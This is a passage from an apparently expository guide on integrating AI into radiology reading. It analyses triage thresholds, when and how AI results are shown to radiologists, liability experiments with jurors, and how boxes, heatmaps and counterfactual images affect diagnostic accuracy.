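This makes skipping the examinations look almost harmless. However, the calculation could subtract only the 20 cancers that radiologists had found in those examinations. Radiologists may have missed others, and finding out how many takes two to three years of follow-up.

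Bernstein and colleagues offer a way to count the cost before a hospital removes any examinations. They tried it on the 114,229 past mammograms mentioned earlier, using an AI model called Mirai. Their framework has three measures:

- The gross false omission rate is the ordinary false omission rate, applied to the examinations that the AI removes.
- The net false omission rate counts only the cancers that radiologists would have found if they had read those examinations. It leaves out cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed, since these would have gone unnoticed anyway.
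- The adjusted net false omission rate also subtracts any additional cancers that radiologists find in the examinations they still read. They might find more because they have fewer to read, or because cancer is more common among them.

The table gives the results for two thresholds. Examinations that score at or below the threshold go unread.

| | Threshold 0.20 | Threshold 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations left unread | 85,220 (75%) | 41,127 (36%) |
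| Cancers among them | 223 | 49 |
| Gross false omission rate | 0.26% | 0.12% |
| Cancers among them that radiologists had found | 141 | 30 |
| Net false omission rate | 0.17% | 0.07% |
| Cancers that radiologists had missed in the remaining examinations | 66 | 129 |
| Change in missed cancers if they now find 30% of those | 121 more | 9 fewer |

At the higher threshold, triage would lose 141 of the 716 cancers that radiologists had found, about one in five. Even if radiologists found all 66 cancers they had previously missed in the remaining examinations, they would still find 75 fewer cancers overall.

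At the lower threshold, Bernstein and colleagues estimate no additional missed cancers. Their estimate assumes that radiologists would find 30% of the cancers they used to miss, a figure the researchers chose as an illustration. Radiologists would have to find at least 23% (30 of 129) to break even. That seems optimistic, because removing a third of the examinations raises the prevalence of cancer among the rest only from 0.76% to 1.1%, a difference a radiologist would hardly notice.

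The share of cancers missed also depends on the product. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a study of 30,724 Norwegian examinations with tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that produces a series of thin slices. The researchers estimated that sending only high-risk examinations to a radiologist could cut reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. This is a far better trade-off between reading saved and cancers missed than Mirai's at the higher threshold, although both studies used past examinations and the AI results did not affect anyone's care.

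A hospital considering rule-out should calculate the net false omission rate on its own past examinations, with the product and threshold it plans to use. The gross rate alone can't show how many cancers its radiologists would have caught.

### Concurrent reading

In concurrent reading, a radiologist sees every image, so in principle she can catch any AI error. She can check the mark on a false positive, but false negatives are harder to catch because the absence of a mark can influence her while she is still searching. The Nottingham readers used concurrent reading, and they found far fewer of the cancers the AI had missed when they read with AI than when they read without it.

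The attraction of concurrent reading is speed. According to *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, radiologists using AI read normal mammograms faster and abnormal ones slightly more slowly. They therefore save time on the examinations where AI misses are hardest to notice. If they do so by searching unmarked images less, they are likely to miss more of the cancers that the AI has missed.

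The effect on reading time may differ for other kinds of imaging. The same guide describes a test on 40 chest CT examinations in which AI did not lengthen reading time and led to additional findings that needed action in five of the examinations.

### Showing the result on request

A hospital can also hide the result until the radiologist asks for it. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier experiments in which people had to either request the AI's advice or wait for a deliberately slow program to give it. In both cases, people relied less on the AI and made better decisions, but took more time. Most experiments of this kind have used lay participants on tasks outside radiology.

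Radiologists may benefit from seeing the AI result only when they ask for it. In the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, AI results helped unsure radiologists but harmed confident ones. If radiologists asked for the result only when unsure, they would get most of the benefit and avoid some of the harm.

But a radiologist who has overlooked a nodule has no reason to request the AI result, so she would never see the AI's mark, even if it was correct. Showing results on request therefore doesn't help with search failures, where AI marks ought to be most useful. It also leaves her exposed to false negatives in difficult cases. For example, if she suspects a faint shadow and requests the AI result, a false negative may persuade her to dismiss the shadow.

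### Second reading after a recorded first opinion

A radiologist who records her opinion before the AI result appears is as likely to find a cancer that the AI missed as she would be without AI. She could still withdraw the finding when she sees that the AI shows nothing. A hospital can guard against this with a rule that a negative AI result alone is never enough reason to withdraw a finding.

With second reading, the radiologist still has to check the AI's false positives, and she can compare each mark with what she has already seen. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists’ Assessment*, a systematic review of AI for lung nodules on CT, found that reporting took less time with concurrent reading and more with second reading. In the two reviewed studies that compared the arrangements directly, sensitivity was about two percentage points higher with second reading.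 The reviewers still considered concurrent reading much more feasible because radiologists are so busy. The European guide describes the evidence comparing the two as limited, with varied results.

A two-point difference in overall sensitivity is a poor measure of how radiologists handle AI errors, because it averages the cases where the AI was wrong with the many more where it was right. Few experiments have compared the two timings and reported separately how wrong AI results affected radiologists.

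Fogliato and colleagues tested the timing of AI results with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present. An AI tool gave a percentage for each finding and flagged those at 60% or above. One group saw these results from the start, while the other gave provisional answers before seeing them and could then revise those answers.

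The radiologists who gave a provisional answer before seeing the AI result rarely changed it. They agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rated it as less useful. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Unlike in the lung nodule review, reading in two steps took no longer. This may be because the radiologists made little use of the AI results once they had committed to an answer.

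So answering first protected the veterinary radiologists from wrong AI results but also made them ignore correct ones. It made them trust the AI less without making them better at recognising its errors. Although the AI in this experiment was more accurate than the participants, the group that followed it more closely was only marginally more accurate than the other group, because it also followed the AI's mistakes.

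The results may not carry over to hospitals. Each participant used only one of the two arrangements, so differences in skill between the groups could explain part of the result. The researchers also chose X-rays on which experts had disagreed, and used the majority opinion of 10 to 13 radiologists as the reference standard. The order had little effect on findings that were critical or life-threatening for the animal, which suggests that radiologists may rely less on the AI when a mistake would be serious.

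### A prompt when the radiologist and the AI disagree

Second reading would work better if radiologists reconsidered their opinion when the AI result differed for a good reason. PRAIM's "safety net" is meant to encourage this by interrupting them only in a few highly suspicious cases.

A radiologist using the Vara viewer reads the mammogram without any marks. If she calls it suspicious, nothing happens. If she calls it normal but the AI considers it highly suspicious, an alert appears with the suspected location, and she has to accept or reject the suggestion. Vara set the threshold so that about 1.5% of examinations would qualify. The counts for the AI group show how often the prompt changed a decision:

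| | Examinations |
|---|---|
| AI score above the safety-net threshold | 3,959 |
| Radiologist had called the examination normal, so the alert appeared | 2,233 |
| Radiologist changed her decision | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled for further tests | 541 |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 |

Radiologists changed their decision after 48% of the alerts. About 38% of the resulting recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 14.5% of all recalls in the AI group. The alerts therefore added few unnecessary recalls per cancer found.

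The 204 cancers are 12% of those found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues say that radiologists would otherwise have missed them. This claim may be too strong, because two radiologists read every mammogram. If the other reader had already called the examination suspicious, it would have gone to the consensus conference without the prompt.

The benefit of finding these cancers also varies. Of the 204, 61 (30%) were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that may never cause harm. Among all cancers in the AI group, the share was 20%.

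Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts. Eisemann and colleagues did not yet know how many of the women in these cases had cancer, so nobody can calculate how often the radiologists were right to reject an alert.

The prompt adds little reading time overall. The median reading took 99 seconds when the examination was above the safety-net threshold and 30 seconds when the AI had no confident result. If each of the 3,959 examinations above the threshold took 69 seconds longer, the average increase would be about one second per woman screened. Consensus conferences on the accepted alerts would add more time.

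Radiologists accepted the alerts more often than in the veterinary experiment, where they rarely revised their answers. One likely reason is that alerts appeared on fewer than 1% of mammograms, which made them worth taking seriously. Radiologists also had to respond to each alert, whereas those in the veterinary experiment could leave their answers unchanged.

### What a disagreement prompt cannot catch

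The safety net is meant to catch cancers that the radiologist misses. It cannot catch one that the AI has also missed, because then the two agree and no alert appears. Radiologists as good as the unaided Nottingham readers would still miss two or three of the nine cancers that the AI missed in the 10,000-mammogram example, and a disagreement prompt would not catch those.

The alert also doesn't appear for cancers that the AI scores as only moderately suspicious. In the AI group, about 39% of examinations were neither tagged as normal nor above the safety-net threshold. Lowering the threshold would produce alerts for some of these cancers, but also many more false alarms. Radiologists might then start rejecting alerts without much thought.

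Even so, this arrangement protects radiologists from the AI's false negatives better than concurrent reading does, because they decide before they learn whether the AI has found anything. PRAIM did not isolate this effect, because the worklist also showed which examinations the AI had classified as normal. Radiologists who get used to a safety net might also search less carefully because they expect it to catch their mistakes. PRAIM took place while its radiologists were still learning to use the software, so it may not show their long-term habits.

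The safety net prompts the radiologist only when the AI finds something suspicious and she does not. A hospital could add a prompt for the opposite case. This might reduce unnecessary recalls, but it would also prompt her to reconsider every cancer that she had found and the AI had missed, so it is a bad way to help radiologists catch the AI's mistakes.

Radiologists also have to see a prompt for it to help. Some radiologists in PRAIM used the Vara viewer to read the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, which had better zoom controls and made it easier to share marks at the consensus conference. In the control group, the AI scored 3,140 examinations above the safety-net threshold, but no radiologist saw an alert for any of them. When AI is optional, radiologists may therefore not use it on the examinations where it would help most.

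Another option is to send the disagreement to someone else. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes using AI in Hungary as an additional reader after two radiologists had read the mammogram. The examinations it flagged went to a further review. This avoids asking radiologists to overturn their own decisions, but each flag takes more staff time. It also can't catch cancers that both the radiologists and the AI missed.

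### Checking a finished chest X-ray reading

PRAIM's safety net compares the radiologist's overall verdict on an examination with the AI's. On a chest X-ray, a radiologist may correctly report one abnormality but overlook another. Both she and the AI would then call the image abnormal, and no alert would appear. *Beyond the First Read* (Vutukuri, Awasthi and colleagues, 2025) describes RADAR, a program that addresses this problem by comparing the locations of abnormalities.

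The radiologist first draws a box around each abnormality she finds. RADAR's detector then draws its own boxes, without naming the type of abnormality. A second component compares each AI box with each of the radiologist's boxes using a measure called intersection over union:

intersection over union = area where the boxes overlap / total area covered by the two boxes

The measure is 0 if the boxes don't overlap and 1 if they match exactly. RADAR suggests a second look at any AI box that scores 0 against all of the radiologist's boxes. She can accept or reject the suggestion.

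The researchers had no collection of real misses to test RADAR on, so they simulated misses by taking X-rays that radiologists had already marked and deleting one box from about 30% of the abnormal images. RADAR found 204 of the 263 abnormalities whose boxes were deleted, a sensitivity (recall) of 0.78. Of all its suggestions, 44% pointed to one of these abnormalities (a precision of 0.44), so it also made about 260 false suggestions.

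RADAR would probably find a smaller share of real misses than of simulated ones. The researchers simulated misses by deleting boxes at random, including boxes around obvious abnormalities that few radiologists would overlook. The abnormalities radiologists actually miss are more often faint or hidden, and AI tends to miss those too. In a separate test of the detector alone, recall was 0.39. The two tests counted abnormalities differently, but the gap is large enough that the higher figure from the simulated misses needs confirmation.

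The rule for comparing boxes also has a weakness. If a radiologist draws a large box around an enlarged heart and misses a nodule behind it, the AI's box around the nodule will overlap with hers, and RADAR will treat the nodule as already found. This could matter in practice because both people and AI often miss disease behind the heart. A better rule might also compare the sizes of the boxes or the types of abnormality.

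Vutukuri and colleagues suggest that moderate precision reduces over-reliance by encouraging radiologists to check the suggestions. This is doubtful, because radiologists who see many false suggestions could just as easily learn to dismiss them all. The researchers also tried a filter that skipped X-rays it classified as normal, which raised precision to 0.48 but lowered recall to 0.69. They decided against it because they considered missed abnormalities more serious.

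RADAR takes between one and twelve seconds to process an image, depending on the computer and file type. Radiologists would probably need longer to draw the boxes, since they normally describe their findings in words. No radiologist has yet used RADAR in a published test, so its effect on their decisions is unknown. The design is promising, but unlike PRAIM's safety net, it has no evidence from routine care yet.

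### How liability can discourage disagreement

All these arrangements depend on radiologists being willing to overrule the AI. They may be less willing if they expect a court to hold overruling it against them.

Bernstein, who led the rule-out study, and his colleagues tested how jurors might see such cases. More than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist who missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer and was then sued. The researchers varied what the participants learned about the AI, and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient:

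| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, and 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In both cases, jurors judged the radiologist more harshly when she had overruled a correct AI result. Telling them how often the AI was wrong reduced this effect a lot for the brain bleed but only slightly for lung cancer. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic and are more sympathetic to radiologists once they know it makes errors.

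These results give radiologists a reason to agree with the AI even when they think it is wrong. If a radiologist dismisses an AI mark as a false positive and is wrong, she may face a harsher jury than if she had never used AI. If she accepts the mark despite her doubts, the patient has further tests, which are usually unnecessary but unlikely to lead to a lawsuit. In the 10,000-mammogram example, accepting every flag to avoid liability would mean nearly a thousand unnecessary recalls.

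A negative AI result creates weaker pressure in the same direction. A radiologist who agrees with it and misses a cancer is no worse off legally than one who misses it without AI, and the jurors were more lenient if they knew the AI's negative results were rarely wrong. She still has good reason to report a cancer she sees, but less legal reason to keep searching after the AI has found nothing.

Radiologists may be judged less harshly for overruling the AI if they first read the scan without it. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. The patient then received a blood-thinning drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI result visible, 74.7% of participants found that she had breached her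 duty of care, compared with 52.9% when she had read it first without AI and then again with it. In the earlier experiment, the figure for a radiologist without AI was similar, at 56.3%.

The patient suffered the same harm in both versions, so the lower figure reflects how careful the radiologist seemed. The experiment can't separate the effect of reading the scan twice from that of forming an opinion before seeing the AI result. A version in which she read the scan twice with AI would help show which matters.

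This is encouraging for second reading and disagreement prompts, since both record that the radiologist formed her own opinion first. The record also shows that she saw the AI's warning and rejected it. Radiologists may read differently depending on whether the hospital keeps the AI result, which Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested on chest X-rays in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*.

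The juror experiments have limits. Participants judged short written cases, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case with each other. As AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) points out, it is unknown whether reading twice protects a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality too. The participants were members of the public, so the results don't show how often radiologists agree with an AI result out of fear of being sued.

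In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein leaves each practice to weigh the lower liability against the extra reading time. For screening, PRAIM's safety net may be a better compromise than a full second reading, because radiologists look again at fewer than 1% of mammograms.

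## Choosing marks, explanations and comparison images

After deciding when the AI result should appear, a hospital must also choose what the radiologist sees. The software may show only the word "abnormal", or add a box, a coloured overlay or images of other patients. This choice affects what she can check for herself.

### What a radiologist can check

| Display | What she can check | What she still can't tell |
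|---|---|---|
| Text label | Whether she agrees about the examination as a whole | Where the software found something |
| Box or outline | Whether the marked place looks like disease | Which features of that place raised the score |
| Heatmap | Which parts of the image probably affected the score | Whether those parts show disease |
| Images of confirmed cases | Whether her patient's image resembles them | Whether the software relied on that resemblance |
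| Counterfactual image | Which visible changes would lower the score | Whether the features that change are disease |

A counterfactual image is a copy of the patient's image in which a second program has weakened certain features so that the AI's score drops.

Suppose the software mistakes a nipple for a nodule. If it gives only a label, the radiologist has to search both lungs for a nodule that isn't there, and she can't be sure she has found what the software reacted to. A box shows her that it marked the nipple. An outline also shows where the software places the edge of a lesion, which helps when a loose box would leave this unclear.

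Boxes and heatmaps often come from different kinds of software. A detector learns from images on which people have marked the lesions, so the position of the box is part of its output. A classifier gives one score for the whole image, and a separate calculation then estimates which pixels influenced that score. The simplest method calculates how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker, and highlights the pixels with the largest effect. Such a heatmap can misrepresent how the classifier reached its score, even when the score is correct. Before buying a product, a hospital should ask the vendor which kind of mark the product draws.

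### Labels and boxes on chest radiographs

The 2023 chest radiograph experiment at Brown University compared a label alone with a label and a box. Bernstein and colleagues had six radiologists read the same 90 radiographs four times, with at least a month between sessions. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT. The analysis covers five radiologists because the sixth had realized that part of the cover story was false.

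The first session had no AI. In the other three, the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in the corner of each image, and the experimenter read it aloud. The radiologists believed they were trying out several AI programs, but one of the researchers had chosen every result. The 90 results were the same in all three sessions. Of these, 78 were correct, eight were false positives and four were false negatives.

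In two of these sessions, the radiologists were told that the AI results would be kept in the patient's file. In the third, they were told the results would not be saved. In one of the two sessions where results were to be kept, each radiograph labelled "Abnormal" also had a box around the suspicious region.

| Session | Cancers missed, when the AI missed them | Unnecessary CTs, when the AI raised a false alarm |
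|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Label, result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Label, result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Label and box, result kept | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The radiologists missed fewer of the four cancers with the box than with the label alone (p = 0.04). They also recommended slightly fewer unnecessary CTs, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19).

The result for missed cancers is odd, because no box appeared on those four radiographs. In both sessions the radiologists saw the same image with the same word, "Normal". Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes on other radiographs saved effort, which left the radiologists more attention for the unmarked ones. A simpler explanation is that the box session always came last, so the radiologists had already seen each cancer three times, once without any AI, and may have remembered some of them. The researchers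 had a good reason for this order, since a box would have revealed the suspicious region for any later session. But it means the experiment can't separate the effect of the box from the effect of practice.

Five radiologists reading four radiographs also make only 20 readings, so a difference of 12.3 percentage points amounts to two or three readings. The 95% confidence intervals overlap widely (21.5% to 46.9% for the label and 9.4% to 39.6% for the box). A hospital shouldn't choose boxes in the hope that they will help radiologists find unmarked cancers. The evidence is better for cancers that the AI did report. Radiologists recognised these more often with a box than with a label alone (p < 0.001), although practice could have helped there too.

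The radiologists wanted a CT for 80.5% of the healthy patients whom the AI had flagged, even though a box should be most useful for false positives. Without AI, they had wanted one for 51.4% of the same patients, so these radiographs probably contained shadows that look like nodules. A box makes it easy to dismiss a mark on a pacemaker, but it does little to help radiologists identify an ambiguous shadow, as Sossavi and colleagues found with benign masses on mammograms.

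Bernstein and colleagues expect wrong AI results to have larger effects in practice, partly because they planted the errors on radiographs that radiologists were likely to read correctly. That is true of the four cancers, which the radiologists almost never missed without AI, but not of the eight healthy patients.

### Keeping or deleting the AI result

Radiologists recommended more unnecessary CTs when they believed the AI result would stay in the patient's file than when they believed it would be deleted (86.0% vs. 80.5%, p = 0.03). They also missed more cancers (33.0% vs. 26.7%), but chance could explain that difference (p = 0.13). This comparison is fairer than the one with boxes because three radiologists had the "kept" session first and two had the "deleted" session first.

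Bernstein and colleagues think that radiologists are less willing to contradict an AI result if the contradiction goes on record. The juror experiments described above suggest that they have reason to worry about this. But this worry accounts for only a small part of the AI's influence, because even when radiologists expected the AI results to be deleted, they recommended far more unnecessary CTs than they had without AI. It may matter more in practice, since no participant risked a real lawsuit.

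Deleting AI results would avoid an error in only about two readings out of 40. The hospital would lose the evidence it needs to find out how often the software is wrong, and a radiologist facing a lawsuit could no longer show the software's result. A hospital could instead keep the results and give radiologists a quick way to record why they disagreed. The Brown experiment did not test this, but the record would at least show the radiologist's reasoning as well as the disagreement.

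### A reader who followed the boxes

Some radiologists may depend on the marks far more than others. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2025), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, tested boxes on 180 chest radiographs, 120 of them with a single nodule or mass. Three radiologists, with 11, five and one years of experience, read the radiographs with boxes and then, at least two weeks later, without them. The researchers placed the boxes so that the supposed AI had a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, and told the radiologists these figures.

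The table shows the share of radiographs that each reader judged correctly, first without boxes and then with them.

| Radiographs | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion with a box on it (96) | 69.8%, 83.3% | 82.3%, 99.0% | 63.5%, 85.4% |
| Lesion without any box (12) | 58.3%, 66.7% | 66.7%, 16.7% | 41.7%, 58.3% |
| No lesion, false box (12) | 100%, 91.7% | 58.3%, 16.7% | 100%, 83.3% |
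| No lesion, no box (48) | 93.8%, 72.9% | 64.6%, 97.9% | 95.8%, 87.5% |

All three readers found more of the lesions that had a box. On the lesions without one, Reader 2 went from eight correct to two when the boxes were switched on, while the other two readers did slightly better.

Another 12 radiographs had an unmarked lesion and a false box elsewhere. The published totals imply that Reader 2 found eight of these lesions without boxes and none with them. Across both groups, this reader found 16 of the 24 unmarked lesions without boxes and two with them.

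Reader 2's overall results don't show the problem. With the boxes, sensitivity rose from 79.2% to 80.8% and specificity from 63.3% to 81.7%, because most of the boxes were right. A hospital would discover the loss only by checking each reader's results separately for the lesions that the AI had missed.

Reader 2 was also by far the fastest. When the box was on the lesion, this reader's median time was 5.2 seconds, compared with 14.6 and 13.2 for the others, and the reader's gaze covered 53% of the lungs, compared with 86% and 74%. The boxes did not cause this speed, since Reader 2 took only 4.4 seconds without them. But someone who looks at only half of the lungs may depend more on a box to show where the lesion is.

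On average, the readers took 4.9 seconds longer with boxes and covered more of the lungs, whereas the mammography readers in Gommers and colleagues' experiment covered less of the breast. The order of the sessions may explain this, because everyone could have read faster the second time. The analysis also includes only radiographs with a correctly placed box, so it doesn't show how the readers searched when the AI had missed something. Three readers are also too few to show how common someone like Reader 2 is.

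### The display that radiologists preferred

Hospitals often choose a display by asking radiologists which one they prefer. *Impact of different artificial intelligence user interfaces* (Tang, Lai and colleagues, 2023) compared radiologists' preferences with their performance. Ten radiologists read 140 chest radiographs, 81 of them with a nodule or mass, without AI and with each of three AI displays.

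| Display | Area under the ROC curve | p-value, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.82 | |
| Text | 0.87 | < 0.001 |
| Text and confidence score | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Text, confidence score and image overlay | 0.80 | 0.66 |

Eight of the ten radiologists preferred the fullest display, but only the plain text clearly improved their performance.

This doesn't show that overlays do harm. The score of 0.77 is as far below the unaided result as 0.87 is above it, but its p-value is much higher, which suggests that the confidence score affected some radiologists very differently from others. Tang and colleagues also averaged over correct and wrong AI results, so the text may have helped radiologists correct errors, or only made them more willing to accept correct results. The experiment does show that a satisfaction survey is a poor way to choose a display.

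### Why a plausible heatmap proves little

According to *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), explanations that show which features the software used can help a physician reject a result that rests on the wrong ones. This works well if a heatmap highlights a pacemaker, but much less well if it highlights something that looks like disease.

Some heatmaps hardly depend on what the software has learned. In *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021) replaced a chest X-ray classifier's learned values with random numbers, layer by layer, redrawing the heatmaps along the way. A heatmap that reflects how the classifier works should soon change beyond recognition. One common method, guided backpropagation, still produced a very similar picture after a significant fraction of the classifier had been randomised. Such heatmaps may do little more than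 trace edges in the image. A bright line around the heart can therefore seem to justify reporting an enlarged heart even if the classifier responded to something else.

A classifier can also be fairly accurate even when its heatmap highlights the wrong area. Cohen and colleagues tested one that had an area under the ROC curve of 0.78 for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). Yet the highlighted pixels barely overlapped with the areas that experts had outlined (intersection over union of 0.01 to 0.03). One radiologist suspected that the classifier was recognising the chest tube that doctors insert to drain the air. A classifier that relied on chest tubes would do badly on patients with an untreated pneumothorax. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the experts' outlines could also explain the poor overlap.

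Even a heatmap that accurately shows what the software used can make a false positive more convincing than it should be. Suppose the software flags 100 chest radiographs for a possible nodule, and 20 of the patients have one. The heatmap highlights a small round shadow in 18 of these 20 patients. It also highlights a small round shadow in 60 of the 80 patients without a nodule, because nipples and blood vessels look round too.

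| What the heatmap highlights | Nodule | No nodule | Probability of a nodule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A round shadow | 18 | 60 | 23% |
| Something else | 2 | 20 | 9% |

Before looking at the heatmap, the radiologist should put the probability of a nodule at 20%. A heatmap that highlights a round shadow should raise this only to 23%, because the software's false alarms usually come from round shadows too. If she treats the heatmap as confirmation, she counts the same shadow twice, as in the pneumonia example above.

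A heatmap on something else is more informative, because it lowers the probability of a nodule to 9%. But two of those 22 patients do have a nodule, so the radiologist still has to search the rest of the image before she dismisses the result.

### Heatmaps with correct and wrong results

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* gives separate results for heatmaps and labels. The participants were 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers, who take X-rays and in some countries also interpret them. They gave a diagnosis before any AI feedback, again after seeing a heatmap, and again after seeing a label with a confidence percentage.

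| | Before AI feedback | After the heatmap | After the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI correct | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

When the AI was correct, participants' accuracy improved only after they saw the label. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell slightly, mostly after they saw the heatmap. On examinations that showed disease, accuracy dropped from 65.9% to 57.6% after the heatmap and then rose to 72.4% after the label. Participants had to guess from the colours whether the AI was reporting disease, which may have confused them.

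The label always came after the heatmap, so the experiment can't show how well the label would have worked alone. The viewing conditions were also far from clinical, with 40 of the 94 participants using a mobile phone.

Readers with more training also found fault with heatmaps. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 12 UK radiographers with postgraduate training in writing diagnostic reports. The radiographers' majority opinion matched the AI's label on 26 of 30 examinations of the arm, hand or shoulder. But on images where they saw an abnormality, they said the heatmap did not overlap it in 45.8% of 144 judgments.

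A reader who rejected the AI's label whenever its heatmap was in the wrong place would probably reject many correct labels. The participants' trust depended more strongly on the heatmap than on the label. But they said they would change their diagnosis in only two of 216 cases, so the experiment is better evidence of what they thought of the AI than of how it affected their accuracy.

Explanations have also failed to protect hospital clinicians from biased software. In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues had hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 did not. Standard predictions with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4% from baseline.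 Systematically biased predictions lowered it by 11.3%, and explanations did not reduce the harm. Radiologists might recognise a poor explanation more often, but the other experiments give little reason to count on it.

Many studies measure whether clinicians trust software more when it explains its results. In the systematic review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*, four of seven imaging studies linked explanations with greater trust. Greater trust is useful when the software is correct but harmful when it is wrong, so a hospital can't use this finding to decide whether to switch explanations on.

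*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* is more relevant to catching errors. Staging means working out how far a cancer has spread. One type of explanation helped radiologists check individual lesions, but not how the software had used them to assign a stage. Another type was trusted most because it resembled clinical reasoning, though that resemblance doesn't show that the stage was right.

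### Images of confirmed cases

Software can also show images of other patients who have the diagnosis it suggests. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) tested a version that shows four images with a physician-confirmed diagnosis beside the patient's X-ray. The physician then decides whether the X-ray shows the same disease as those images.

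Solomon and colleagues asked 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists, to diagnose 12 chest X-rays each. The display varied between X-rays, and the AI was wrong on a third of them.

| Display | Accuracy when the AI was correct | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| AI diagnosis | 64% | 27% |
| AI diagnosis and heatmap | 65% | 25% |
| AI diagnosis and four confirmed cases | 69% | 27% |

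The confirmed cases may have helped physicians accept the AI's correct diagnoses, although the margins of error are about 12 percentage points either way. They did not help physicians correct the AI's wrong diagnoses. Solomon and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 70% with confirmed cases, but this figure covers only the X-rays the AI diagnosed correctly. Accuracy across all the X-rays was about 55%, compared with 52% for the AI diagnosis alone.

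On X-rays the AI got wrong, physicians were no less accurate with the AI than without it. They had little accuracy to lose, because physicians reading alone got only 24% of these X-rays right. Many of those who followed a wrong AI diagnosis would probably have chosen another wrong one by themselves. Solomon and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that physicians fall back on their own expertise when the AI is wrong, but the low accuracy without AI could also explain it.

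The comparison images may also favour the AI's answer. If the software mistakes a harmless shadow for a mass, the physician sees four patients with masses and none of the many healthy people with similar shadows. Adding confirmed lookalikes, such as a nipple shadow shown beside a nodule, would let her compare both possibilities. This seems a more promising way to catch false positives, but Solomon and colleagues did not try it.

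A 2022 experiment compared boxes with example images. In it, 220 US physicians each diagnosed eight chest radiographs with advice from a simulated AI, which was wrong for two of the eight. Most of the physicians were still in training, and 132 were in radiology. One group saw boxes on the radiograph, and the other saw a typical example of the suggested diagnosis. When the advice was correct, physicians who saw boxes were more accurate (92.8%) than those who saw examples (85.3%). When it was wrong, accuracy was 23.6% with boxes and 26.1% with examples, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

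The physicians also accepted the advice more quickly when it came with a box, whether or not it was correct. For one normal radiograph, the simulated AI sometimes reported pneumonia. Six of the 28 physicians who saw this false positive with a box gave the right answer, compared with 11 of the 28 who saw it with an example image. Those with the example spent an average of 30 seconds on the advice, and those with the box spent 16 seconds. One radiograph isn't enough to establish a difference between the displays, but comparing two images may have given physicians more time to doubt the advice.

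### Images altered to lower the AI's score

A counterfactual image shows directly what the software's score depends on. Cohen and colleagues make one with an autoencoder, a pair of programs that work in sequence. The encoder compresses an X-ray into a code, which is a list of 4,608 numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the X-ray from the code. The researchers calculate how the classifier's score would change with each number and then shift the whole code in that direction:

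altered code = original code + λ × (rate at which the score changes with each number)

The decoder turns the altered code back into an X-ray. A negative λ lowers the score and a positive λ raises it. The researchers repeat this with several values of λ to make a short looping video in which the feature fades and returns. They choose the range so that the score falls by 30% at one end and rises by 5% at the other.

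Researchers use the decoder to keep the changes visible and realistic. Altering the pixels directly could lower the score through scattered changes too faint to see. With the decoder, a heart that the classifier labels as enlarged appears to shrink. *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* describes a false positive in which the classifier labeled a port (a device under the skin for giving drugs) as a mass. The port shrank in the video, which made the mistake obvious.

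The method can only show features that the decoder can reproduce. When Cohen and colleagues made the code too short, small details such as ribs disappeared from the rebuilt X-rays. Such a decoder might also lose small nodules.

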